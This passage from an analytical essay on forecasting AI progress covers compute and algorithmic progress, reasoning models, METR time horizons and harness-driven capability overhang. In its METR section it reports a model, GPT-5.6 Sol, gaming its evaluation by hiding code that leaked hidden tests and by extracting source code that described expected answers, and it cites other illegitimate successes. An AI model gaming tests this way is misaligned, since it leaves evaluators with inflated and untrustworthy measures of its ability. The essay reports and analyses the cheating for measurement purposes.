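Cunningham and colleagues show how much that result can vary. In their notation, C is now a model's capability, A is the quality of its methods and T is its training compute. The conventional formula is:

C = A · T

They contrast it with an extreme case in which methods help only when there is enough compute to use them:

C = min(A, T) · T

The term min(A, T) is whichever of the two is smaller. The table starts with A and T both at 10.

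| Methods, A | Compute, T | A · T | min(A, T) · T |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 100 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 400 |

Doubling A alone doubles capability under the first formula and adds nothing under the second until T also grows. The formulas agree in the other three rows. They give identical results whenever compute has kept pace with methods, so we can't tell which formula is right from a history in which compute and methods rose together.

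The residual method would also mislead a forecaster if the second formula held and methods had advanced further than compute. Capability would then equal T², so dividing by T would give T as the estimate of A. The forecaster would mistake growth in compute for steady algorithmic progress.

Cunningham and colleagues say that the Transformer experiments "show conclusively" that the first formula is wrong. The experiments do contradict it for the move from LSTMs to Transformers, within the range tested. They don't support anything as extreme as the second formula, since other innovations helped about equally at every scale.

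### If compute growth slows

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses growth rates of 4.1x a year for compute and 2.1x for methods, which together make effective compute grow about 8.6x a year. If compute stopped growing, effective compute would still grow 2.1x a year under C = A · T, but under the second formula progress would stop as soon as methods caught up with compute.

The likely outcome lies between these. According to the fitted curves, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 77x at 2017 compute levels and 352x at 2023 levels. This kind of growth requires no new discovery, but it would end if compute stopped growing. A developer whose budget was frozen at a high level would still get the full benefit of the next major innovation, so the slow progress measured at small scale doesn't predict progress at the frontier.

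A shortage of compute might also delay that innovation. Researchers usually try ideas in small runs first, where a method that helps only at large scale could look useless. Mertens and colleagues likewise expect frontier progress to slow if compute growth slows, though their regression can't show by how much.

The slower rate directly affects developers with small budgets. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares developers whose spending grows exponentially with developers on a fixed budget, and assumes that both benefit equally from better methods. At 2.1x a year, better methods alone would raise a fixed-budget developer's effective compute 100-fold in about six years. The total gain of 20x measured at 10¹⁶ operations implies only about 1.3x a year, at which the same increase would take about 17 years. Real small developers use far more than 10¹⁶ operations,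 so their rate should fall between these two.

According to Fogelson and colleagues' mathematics, developers with a fixed budget still eventually catch up on any test with a maximum score, as long as their effective compute keeps growing exponentially. Catching up would take longer if algorithmic progress depended on scale.

### Automated research on a fixed compute budget

If AI systems took over the work of improving AI, better methods might produce better researchers, who would find still better methods. Cunningham and colleagues calculate when this loop would speed itself up without more compute or human labour:

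(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of methods on capability) > 1

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, serves as the measure of capability. The first term is about 1 because methods and research effort have both been growing roughly threefold a year. The third is about 6.5, so a tenfold increase in compute goes with about 15 more index points. The loop would therefore sustain itself if one extra index point raised research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

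Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive after a rise of 16 index points. That is about 9% per point if the gain is spread evenly. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but they expect the effect per point to be rising.

The 6.5 comes from comparing models with different amounts of compute. Applying it to improvements in methods assumes the first formula, in which multiplying A has the same effect as multiplying T. If better methods on fixed compute were only half as effective as that formula assumes, the third term would be 3.25 and the threshold about 31%. Under the second formula, with A and T equal, the third term would be zero however much methods improved, and no rise in research productivity would be enough.

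The first term has a similar weakness because it uses Ho and colleagues' estimate of threefold yearly progress, and some of that progress may depend on growing compute. If so, research on a fixed budget would yield less, and the threshold would be even higher.

Cunningham and colleagues add a caveat that suggests progress could be faster. Methods may have suited large training runs because developers were scaling up and looked for methods that would help. If compute were fixed, human or AI researchers would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic laboratories already do. The historical record would then understate what automated research could achieve.

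The 50-fold fall in the compute needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score shows that developers can make small models much more efficient. But they sometimes train small models with help from larger "teacher" models, whose compute the regression doesn't count, so some of that efficiency gain may still depend on scale.

Early evidence also comes from METR, which had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements quickly but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while the returns to human labour fell off much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one task.

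## The faster progress since 2024 and what reasoning models contributed to it

Mertens and colleagues left reasoning models out of their regression, so their results don't cover the models that have led most benchmarks since late 2024. Developers train these models, mainly with reinforcement learning, to write out their reasoning. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Measured progress has been faster since about then, and forecasts for the next few years depend heavily on why it sped up.

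### How Epoch AI tested for a speed-up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate, in logarithms, so that steady doubling appears as a straight line
- an index combining several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks for which a model must submit working code

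The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest-growing was a single straight line, and the fastest-growing was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. Another was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The two lines could differ in height as well as slope, which allowed for a sudden jump.

A more flexible curve usually fits past data better, even if it predicts badly. The researchers therefore fitted each curve only to models released before a cutoff date and measured its error over the following six months. They then added the next data point and repeated the test. For the Epoch index, the earliest cutoff was June 2024.

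Using one line for reasoning models and another for the rest predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started higher than the others and then improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so the evidence for a speed-up is stronger than the evidence for two separate lines. The test also slightly favors the two lines, because the researchers knew by 2026 that reasoning models were worth separating, while no forecaster could have drawn a line for them in June 2024.

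On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted progress best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. But the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change in the trend.

If Epoch AI's explanation is right, the speed-up may be narrower than the headline result suggests. The three measures that sped up draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reward training is easiest. Performance on ordinary work may not have kept pace. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the institute tried six models on its own staff's tasks in November 2026. None met its standard for an employee, including two that had the highest scores on its index. But one round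 of tests isn't enough to determine whether progress on such work has also sped up.

### A jump or a steeper slope

Epoch AI repeated the analysis of its index in September 2026. The best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models. When o1-preview came out, the trend line for reasoning models was already about 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace.

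Forecasters may be able to extrapolate the steeper slope, but they shouldn't extrapolate the jump, which happened only once. In late 2024 it was hard to tell the two apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the top score of 130.0 in June, and o1 scored 142.7 in December, a rise equivalent to almost 26 points a year. The table shows three ways of projecting o1's score forward to 11 December 2025.

| Explanation of the rise | Later pace, points a year | Forecast |
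|---|---:|---:|
| A jump, followed by the old pace | 6.4 | 149.0 |
| A jump, followed by the pace Epoch AI later measured | 14.2 | 156.6 |
| A new, faster pace with no jump | 25.7 | 167.9 |

GPT-5.2 Pro came out that day and scored 155.1. A forecast that treated the whole rise as a faster pace of progress would have been 13 points too high, and one that treated it all as a one-time jump would have been 6 points too low. The middle forecast was close, but its slope was estimated partly from the scores it predicts, so nobody could have made it at the time.

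For longer forecasts, the slope matters far more than the jump. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, while the other line, extended to the same date, reaches about 147. The original jump accounts for less than 5 points of that 23-point gap.

### What else changed in 2024

Crediting the faster progress since 2024 to "reasoning" is risky. Epoch AI warns that heavier reinforcement learning, reasoning tokens and more inference compute (the computation a model uses each time it answers) all arrived within a few months. Because they arrived so close together, comparing Epoch's two trend lines can't separate their effects.

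The lines also cover mostly different periods. The line for non-reasoning models ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, after which Epoch AI counts every model as a reasoning model. The two lines overlap for less than six months, so anything else that sped up progress after early 2025 would also make the reasoning line steeper.

Non-reasoning models were already improving quickly by 2024. In Epoch AI's table, their best score rose only from 126.2 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 126.5 (Claude 3 Opus, February 2024), but over the following year it rose 11 points, to 137.6 with GPT-4.5. Their average of 6 points a year therefore combines a year of almost no progress with a year of progress not far below the reasoning models' 14 points. The individual scores have error margins of several points, and GPT-4 may have been unusually far ahead for its time, but the comparison suggests that reasoning models did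 not cause all of the acceleration.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI raises the same doubt. It dated a 90% speed-up in the index to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. That date might result from the shape of the fitted curve, since a line that can bend but not jump has to bend early to reach the reasoning models' higher scores. For METR's time horizon, the analysis found a 40% speed-up in October 2024.

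The evidence about the jump is better, because DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, which makes the two fairly close to compare. R1 scored 139.7 on the index and V3 scored 133.1, so reasoning training and longer answers together added 6.6 points without any additional pre-training. The comparison doesn't show whether they taught the model anything new or made it use ability it already had, the same question that divided researchers over Qwen2.5.

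Newer models have also improved when they can't write out their reasoning, and this gain can't come from writing more reasoning tokens. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers' earlier median prediction was about 7 minutes by 2028. The new estimate is rough because Astra nearly reached the top of their task suite, and it isn't comparable with METR's time horizons.

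### Gains that users pay for every time

The share of progress that comes from inference compute matters because that progress may be expensive to continue. Developers pay for training once and spread the cost over all their users, but they pay again for each long answer.

The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress from scaling compute to weaken substantially. In his view, reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting a model make productive use of longer outputs. As reinforcement learning approaches its limits, developers would have only inference left to scale. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarizes and partly disputes his argument.

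Ord's main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published for o1 in 2024, showing results on the AIME mathematics competition. Using 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since the second gain was roughly half the first, reinforcement learning would need about 10,000 times more compute to match what inference gained from 100 times more.

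Epoch AI considers this evidence thin. The charts contain few data points and their compute axes have no numbers. Reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since then. In one set of small-scale experiments, a newer method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from the same proportional increase in compute.

Epoch AI's other objection is that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to answer about 27% of FrontierMath's problems correctly, and that December GPT-5.2 needed 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

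Epoch AI adds that benchmarks may exaggerate the decline, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) likewise found that the price of reaching a given level of benchmark performance was falling fast, although much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models.

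These falling costs show that today's capabilities will become cheaper, but a steep trend also requires new capabilities every year. Suppose each year's best model costs ten times as much per task as matching the previous year's best model costs by then. If costs fall tenfold a year, spending per task at the frontier stays constant. If they fall fivefold, that spending doubles every year and is 32 times higher after five years. Both rates are within Epoch AI's range, so its estimate doesn't settle whether the trend is affordable.

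Rising costs per task are less worrying if the tasks are getting larger. The AI safety organization Redwood Research makes this distinction in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. A model that takes on ten-hour jobs instead of one-hour jobs will use more tokens, but a human would also charge ten times as much. Redwood Research estimates that models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of the human cost, and that this share hasn't risen as the models have improved.

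If that is right, spending per task could rise about thirtyfold before it reached the cost of having a human do the task. That would also require enough chips, and Epoch AI thinks a shortage of compute is likely if current trends continue. It expects a shortage to raise the price of the most capable models while cheaper ones keep improving. Ord's argument is therefore a good reason to watch spending per task, but not yet strong evidence that the faster trend is ending.

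### Two forecasts from the same starting point

Small differences in an assumed growth rate become very large in a forecast. METR (2026) released a revised task suite in January and gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. If the horizon H doubles every d days, then after t days it is:

H = 320 · 2^(t / d)

METR found that the time horizon of models since 2024 has doubled every 89 days. Another year at that pace would bring the horizon to about 92 hours. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time was 196.5 days, and a year at that pace would bring the horizon to about 19 hours. A forecaster who credits the faster pace to lasting causes will predict a horizon about five times longer than one who expects a return to the old pace.

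Some of the speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. On METR's previous suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. With that figure and the same starting point, the one-year forecast falls from 92 hours to 54. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. This made the trend steeper even though the models hadn't changed. METR considers the new suite better overall.

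METR corrected its calculations in March 2026 by removing a penalty on steep curves from its statistical method. Its note on modelling assumptions reports that this lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which quotes METR's data file as of October 2026, gives Opus 4.5 a corrected horizon of about 4.9 hours. The table starts from that value and compares both forecasts with later measurements.

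| Date in 2026 | Forecast, doubling every 89 days | Forecast, doubling every 207 days | METR's measurement (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 5 February | 8.7 hours | 6.3 hours | Claude Opus 4.6: 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) |
| Early April | 14 hours | 8 hours | Claude Mythos Preview, early version: 17.4 hours (8.5 to 55.1) |
| 26 June | 26 hours | 10 hours | GPT-5.6 Sol: no reliable value |

The central estimates for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are above both forecasts, which favors the faster pace. However, the interval for Opus 4.6 includes both forecasts, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its values above 16 hours are unreliable.

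### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR estimates a horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

- p is the predicted chance that the model completes a task.
- t is the time the task takes a skilled human.
- h is the 50% time horizon.
- β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- σ is the S-shaped function used in the SWE-bench forecast.

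Near the top of the range, the fit can give a model a shorter horizon for strictly better results. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, so it dropped to 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

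A few tasks can also change the result. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is much closer to the slow forecast. Most of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. On two of them, Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 25%, while Opus 4.6 reached 86% and 100%.

Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained Opus 4.6 on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR thinks the model is probably just good at tasks like these, which involve optimizing a program or a model. If so, leaving them out would remove real ability from the measurement. In a January 2026 METR note, one of the metric's main authors had already warned that many people overstate the precision of time horizons.

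No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so METR couldn't have confirmed a 92-hour horizon even if the fast forecast were correct. Metavert reports that Mythos Preview, added on 8 May, was still the latest model on METR's tracker in early October. METR's *Notes*, which run to mid-November, list no newer estimate.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it couldn't produce a reliable horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated too often. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

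| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Whether the slow or the fast forecast appears correct depends on how METR scores cheating. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which puts Sol close to the slow forecast of 10 hours for late June. If METR leaves out the cheating attempts, Sol is far above the fast forecast of 26 hours.

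Like leakage, cheating inflates a score, but it happens during the test, so searching the training data won't find it. Cheating requires skill that may matter for safety, but that skill isn't the ability to complete the assigned work. How often a model cheats can also depend on the prompts and the wording of the task, as METR points out, so the same model could get a different horizon under different instructions.

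No scoring rule fully solves the problem. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, completing three honestly, failing three and cheating on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. Without cheating, its rate would have been somewhere between these, because it might have completed some of the four tasks honestly.

Leaving out the four attempts gives 50%, but that is right only if the model would have succeeded on them as often as on the others. It might not have, because a model may well cheat most when it is stuck. For Sol, leaving out the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is partly why the interval is so wide.

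METR doesn't regard any of the three values as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol wasn't significantly more capable than the leading models on software and research tasks. Sol's score of 161.1 on Epoch AI's index is consistent with that judgment, since the highest score in the September table was 162.5, for Claude Fable 5. But METR's judgment isn't an independent check on the trend, because METR used the trend to assess Sol.

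Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in its standard harness, but other models cheat too. Metavert cites a May 2026 METR report in which reviewers judged that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. If newer models cheat more and testers miss some of it, progress will look faster than it is.

### Forecasting without knowing the causes

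Given these difficulties, a forecaster might reasonably ignore attribution and extend the overall trend. Suppose an index gains 10 points a year, of which 5 come from training compute, 3 from better methods and 2 from inference. If each source keeps adding the same amount, a forecaster who knows only the total will predict the next year correctly. A forecaster who estimates each source separately may do worse, because estimates of algorithmic progress alone vary widely.

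The overall rate of progress may stay steady while its sources change, because developers can move money from a source that is running out to one that works better. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, even though developers changed how they trained and used language models several times. The Apollo forecast for SWE-bench Verified didn't account for the causes of progress, but it was fairly accurate for strong elicitation.

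The 2024 break shows how this approach can fail. Epoch AI's line for models without reasoning, extended from September 2024, reaches about 144 in June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month. The 19-point error equals about three years of progress at the old pace. The Apollo forecast for simple harnesses was also far too low, probably for the same reason.

Better attribution of past gains wouldn't have prevented this error by itself. Dividing 2023's progress between compute and methods couldn't have shown how much a new kind of training would add a year later. Forecasters would have had to study the new training directly.

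Knowing the source of capability gains became more useful for forecasting after o1 appeared. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning then made up only a small part of the total cost of training. Developers could therefore increase it quickly, which made a period of faster progress more plausible than a single jump. For the same reason, progress may slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute and can grow only as fast as the total budget.

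Since the break, the index has again followed a straight line for nearly two years. Forecasters can sensibly extend that line a few months without knowing its causes in detail. To extend it several years, they need to check whether reinforcement learning, spending per task and undetected cheating are still changing at the same rates.

Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model on 1 January 2027 runs from 166 to 176. It allows for errors in the scores and for models falling above or below the trend line, but it assumes the line continues. The 19-point error after 2024 was almost twice the width of that interval.

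## Estimates of capability overhang: from compute equivalents to GPT-6 Astra's two scores

Some of next year's progress may already exist in this year's models as a capability overhang. To estimate it, researchers keep the trained model fixed, change its prompts, tools or harness, and measure the difference in performance. The estimate depends on which two conditions they compare, so a model can have a large overhang relative to a bare prompt and none relative to the product its customers already use.

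### Converting an improvement into training compute

Ten points on one benchmark may be worth more than ten points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted improvements into compute-equivalent gains. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
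2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute, with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The survey covers language models from 2020 to 2023, which are now far out of date. One example is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Toolformer took about 1.5 × 10²² operations to train and GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³, but Toolformer scored higher on questions about facts, mathematics and time.

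C′ / C > (3.1 × 10²³) / (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20.7

The result is a lower bound because Toolformer did better than GPT-3. The fine-tuning used only about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

Most of the techniques in the survey were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and many were worth more than a 20-fold increase. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the original training compute. Some techniques made the model need more compute to run. Having a second model pick the best of 100 attempts at a mathematics problem was worth more than a 26-fold increase in training compute, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce.

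These gains apply to narrow tasks. Toolformer's gain was more than 7x on question answering, but it had none on translation, even though it had a translation tool. Training a model with 20 times more compute would improve it at nearly everything, so the 20x figure doesn't measure how much better Toolformer was overall.

Davidson and colleagues also relied entirely on other researchers' experiments, and the models they compared often differed in more than the technique. Step 3 requires the least compute that would be enough, but GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens, far fewer than is optimal under the Chinchilla scaling rules. A model with a better balance of parameters and data might have matched GPT-3 with less compute, so the true gain could be below 20x.

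### Gains that overlap and gains counted twice

The combined gain from several techniques may not equal the sum of their separate gains. Suppose a calculator lets a model solve 20 more problems on a test, and picking the best of many attempts lets it solve 15 more. If 10 of those problems are the same, the two techniques together add 25 problems instead of 35.

Some techniques do combine well. On two mathematics tests, fine-tuning on carefully cleaned data and then taking the most common of many answers improved performance as much as a more than 2,000-fold increase in training compute would. Davidson and colleagues leave open how much all the techniques could achieve together and how their value changes in larger models.

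Gains can also overlap across model generations, because developers build successful techniques into training. Prompting a model to reason step by step was worth about 9x on some mathematics tests in 2022. Researchers soon began fine-tuning models on reasoning the models had written, and today's reasoning models reason step by step without a special prompt. An analyst can then credit the same gain to both the prompt and the next model, as in this invented case.

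| | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old model | 30 | 50 |
| New model, trained to reason step by step | 60 | 60 |

An analyst who credits the prompt with 20 points and the new model with 30 has counted 50 points of progress, although scores rose by 30. The old model could already reach 50 with the prompt, so the new one added 10. A forecast that the prompt will raise the new model's score to 80 would repeat the mistake.

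### One model, two scores on the same day

Two recent scores show how much a harness can affect a model's result. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of grid-based games whose rules and goals the player must discover. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and published both results on the day the model launched in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

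These percentages measure efficiency as well as success. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, give the score for each completed level as:

S = min((h / a)², 1.15)

Here h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model used. A model that takes 40 actions where the baseline is 20 scores 25% for that level. Later levels count for more, so a model that clears the first three of six levels at the human pace and then loses track of the game scores only 6/21 of the total, about 29%.

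The harnesses differ mainly in what earlier information the model can still use. The Standard harness sends back earlier observations and the model's visible replies, but not its private reasoning. It prompts the model to write down anything it may need later, and drops the oldest turns when the history gets too long. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the private reasoning between requests and replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary (OpenAI calls this process compaction).

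ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

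The two headline scores are the best in each column, and they come from different effort settings. When the scores are compared at the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 to 81 points depending on the setting, so Astra has no single overhang on this benchmark. The Provider Adapter runs were cheaper at every setting, so extra spending doesn't explain the gap. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000.

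This gap would be difficult to express as a compute-equivalent gain. Step 3 would require estimating how much training compute a model needs to score 99.9% in the Standard harness, and no model has come close to that score.

### Claims that each score supports

ARC Prize calls the Standard harness an "apples-to-apples" comparison because every developer's model gets the same minimal interface and must manage its own memory. The foundation originally kept custom harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than the harness designer's. A test reported by The Decoder supports that reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on a game the designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

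The 62.7% score is therefore the one to compare with earlier Standard results, such as 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 set the previous record, 30.2%, in July. Opus 5 ran only at high effort. Astra scored 54.8% at high effort, so its lead at the same nominal setting was about 25 points instead of 33.

The 99.9% score shows that Astra can solve nearly all of these games when it has the memory features its developer intended. An evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous ability, such as hacking, needs to test the model with such features enabled. ARC Prize's finding that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels also comes from the Provider Adapter, so it doesn't show that Astra would be as efficient in the Standard harness. Neither score establishes human-level general intelligence, and ARC Prize says it isn't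 claiming that.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, including one by The Next Web, which later published *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. By that comparison, the new model accounts for 92 points of progress, but the difference between the two models is 55 points in the Standard harness.

But using the same interface doesn't necessarily disadvantage every model equally. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company trains its models to work with retained reasoning and compaction. Turning both on raised Sol's score on the benchmark's public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. A model trained to keep its plans in visible notes might lose much less in the Standard harness. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument, but the effect on its own model is large.

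Separating the model's contribution from the harness's would also require Sol's Provider Adapter score on the same games as Astra's. If Sol gained 25 points on those games, as it did on the public ones, it would score about 33%, and Astra's lead would be about 67 points in the Provider Adapter, compared with 55 in the Standard harness. This is a rough guess because the games and software differ.

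Double counting is a risk here too. Part of the 37-point gap between Astra's scores may come from training that taught the model to use its own earlier reasoning. An analyst who credits those points to the harness shouldn't also credit them to better training. The gap is an overhang relative to the Standard test, but most customers already use the extra ability, since ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product Codex retain reasoning and use compaction.

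### Summaries, notes and retained reasoning

Astra's results don't show which feature of the Provider Adapter mattered most. The 96.7% score with reasoning effort set to "none" suggests that retained reasoning isn't essential, if that setting leaves no reasoning to retain.

In *When the Harness Decides Success*, Lencevicius (2026) changed the features one at a time for a different model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table gives the model's average score on four games.

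| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Private reasoning retained | Average score |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Dropped (Standard) | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Summarized | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summarized | No | No | 36.3 |
| Summarized (Provider Adapter) | No | Yes | 71.8 |

Replacing dropped turns with summaries closed 86% of the gap between the two harnesses, without retaining any private reasoning. Removing the invitation to take notes then reopened 43% of the gap, and retaining private reasoning, the last change, closed the remaining 57%. As in the Shapley example earlier, the credit each change gets depends on the order of the changes.

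The evidence is weak because Lencevicius counted one run per combination and game, and chose games where the gap was already large. Two runs of the same Standard setup on one game scored 58 and 18. On that game, the share credited to retained reasoning would fall from 57% to 35% if Lencevicius had counted a different run of the setup with summaries but no invitation to take notes.

A second experiment gives clearer evidence of why memory matters. A low-cost OpenAI model had to use a fact from earlier in a long task. After the harness dropped the fact, the model succeeded every time if it could look the fact up again, but only 7.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, if it couldn't. In ARC-AGI-3, a player has to work out the rules from its own earlier moves, so dropping those moves can do lasting damage to its performance.

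### The dispute over how much ability goes unused

In 2025, people working on AI safety argued online about whether current models had a large overhang. One side thought competition pushed companies to train the next model before they had learned to use the last one. People had discovered most of GPT-3's known abilities only after its release, and better prompting, fine-tuning and harnesses would probably reveal more in newer models. If so, a model could pass a safety threshold long before any test showed it.

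Sceptics replied that models often failed at unfamiliar code or difficult bugs because their reasoning was too shallow, and that a better harness could do little to fix this. One participant thought the overhang had shrunk or stayed about the same since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now drew out much of the easily accessible ability. Very heavy use of inference compute might still give existing models the abilities of models 6 to 12 months away, but at an impractical cost. Another participant noted that Claude Opus 4 scored about 67% on SWE-bench with little more than a command line, not far below its 74% with a fuller setup.

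The two sides agreed more about work that is hard to check automatically. Several sceptics accepted that models might have unused ability in such work, since developers had put much less effort into training and harnesses for it than for programming. One also took the rise of reasoning models as evidence that earlier models had an overhang that better post-training could draw out.

One sceptic proposed testing whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could, with the best possible elicitation, match today's. A match would be strong evidence of an overhang, but a failure would be weaker evidence against one, since someone might discover a better technique later. The sides also disagreed about what should count. The sceptic excluded enormous spending on inference and objected that a detailed prompt for one task relies on its author's intelligence.

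### New harnesses on older models

Fox and colleagues came close to running this test in July 2026. Their harness, PRO-LONG, saves every observation and action in a log file and lets the model search the file with code. With PRO-LONG, Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, averaged 42.4% on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2%, although its official score was 0.4%.

So Opus 4.6 in a better harness beat the record that Opus 5 set in the Standard harness more than five months later. The comparison is rough because the official scores come from a different set of games. Leaked games probably don't explain the result, since Opus 4.6 came out before the benchmark. PRO-LONG's prompt is also only about 30 lines, which leaves little room for hints about particular games.

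Older models still trailed newer ones in the same harness. Claude Fable 5 scored 82.1% in PRO-LONG, counting the better of two attempts at each game, while GPT-5.5 scored only 60.1%, counting the best of five. The results are therefore evidence of a large overhang relative to the Standard harness, but they also show that newer models were much more capable.

More elaborate harnesses have produced higher scores. NVIDIA reported that Opus 5 scored 100% on the public games in its AVO harness, which has persistent memory and a supervisor that steps in when the model gets stuck. Opus 5's official score was about 30%, but NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference to AVO, since the reasoning setting and test conditions also differed. Another harness, Tycho, reached 100% with Sol, whose official score was 7.8%.

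These are impressive results for models only months older than Astra, but human engineers designed the harnesses and could study the public games. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) tested models without that help. Each model built its own harness, revised it twice after seeing results from five games, and then played 20 others. Opus 5 averaged about 40% in its final harnesses, compared with 100% in Tycho at the same reasoning setting. Some of the difference could come from Tycho's memory system or larger number of model calls rather than from human help.

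The same experiment gives a reason to discount scores on games that designers used for development. Across all the models, two revisions raised scores by 8.4 points on the five games used for feedback, but by only 2.8 points on the others, a gain that was not statistically significant.

None of these harness experiments tested a model from 12 or 18 months earlier. Fine-tuning older and newer models equally on MMLU revealed unused ability in the older ones, but only on a multiple-choice test, so it doesn't show that an old model could do a modern agent's work.

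### Harnesses that only newer models can use

People can also overestimate an overhang. In the earlier invented example, a new harness raised only the new model's score, so the old model had no overhang that this harness could draw out.

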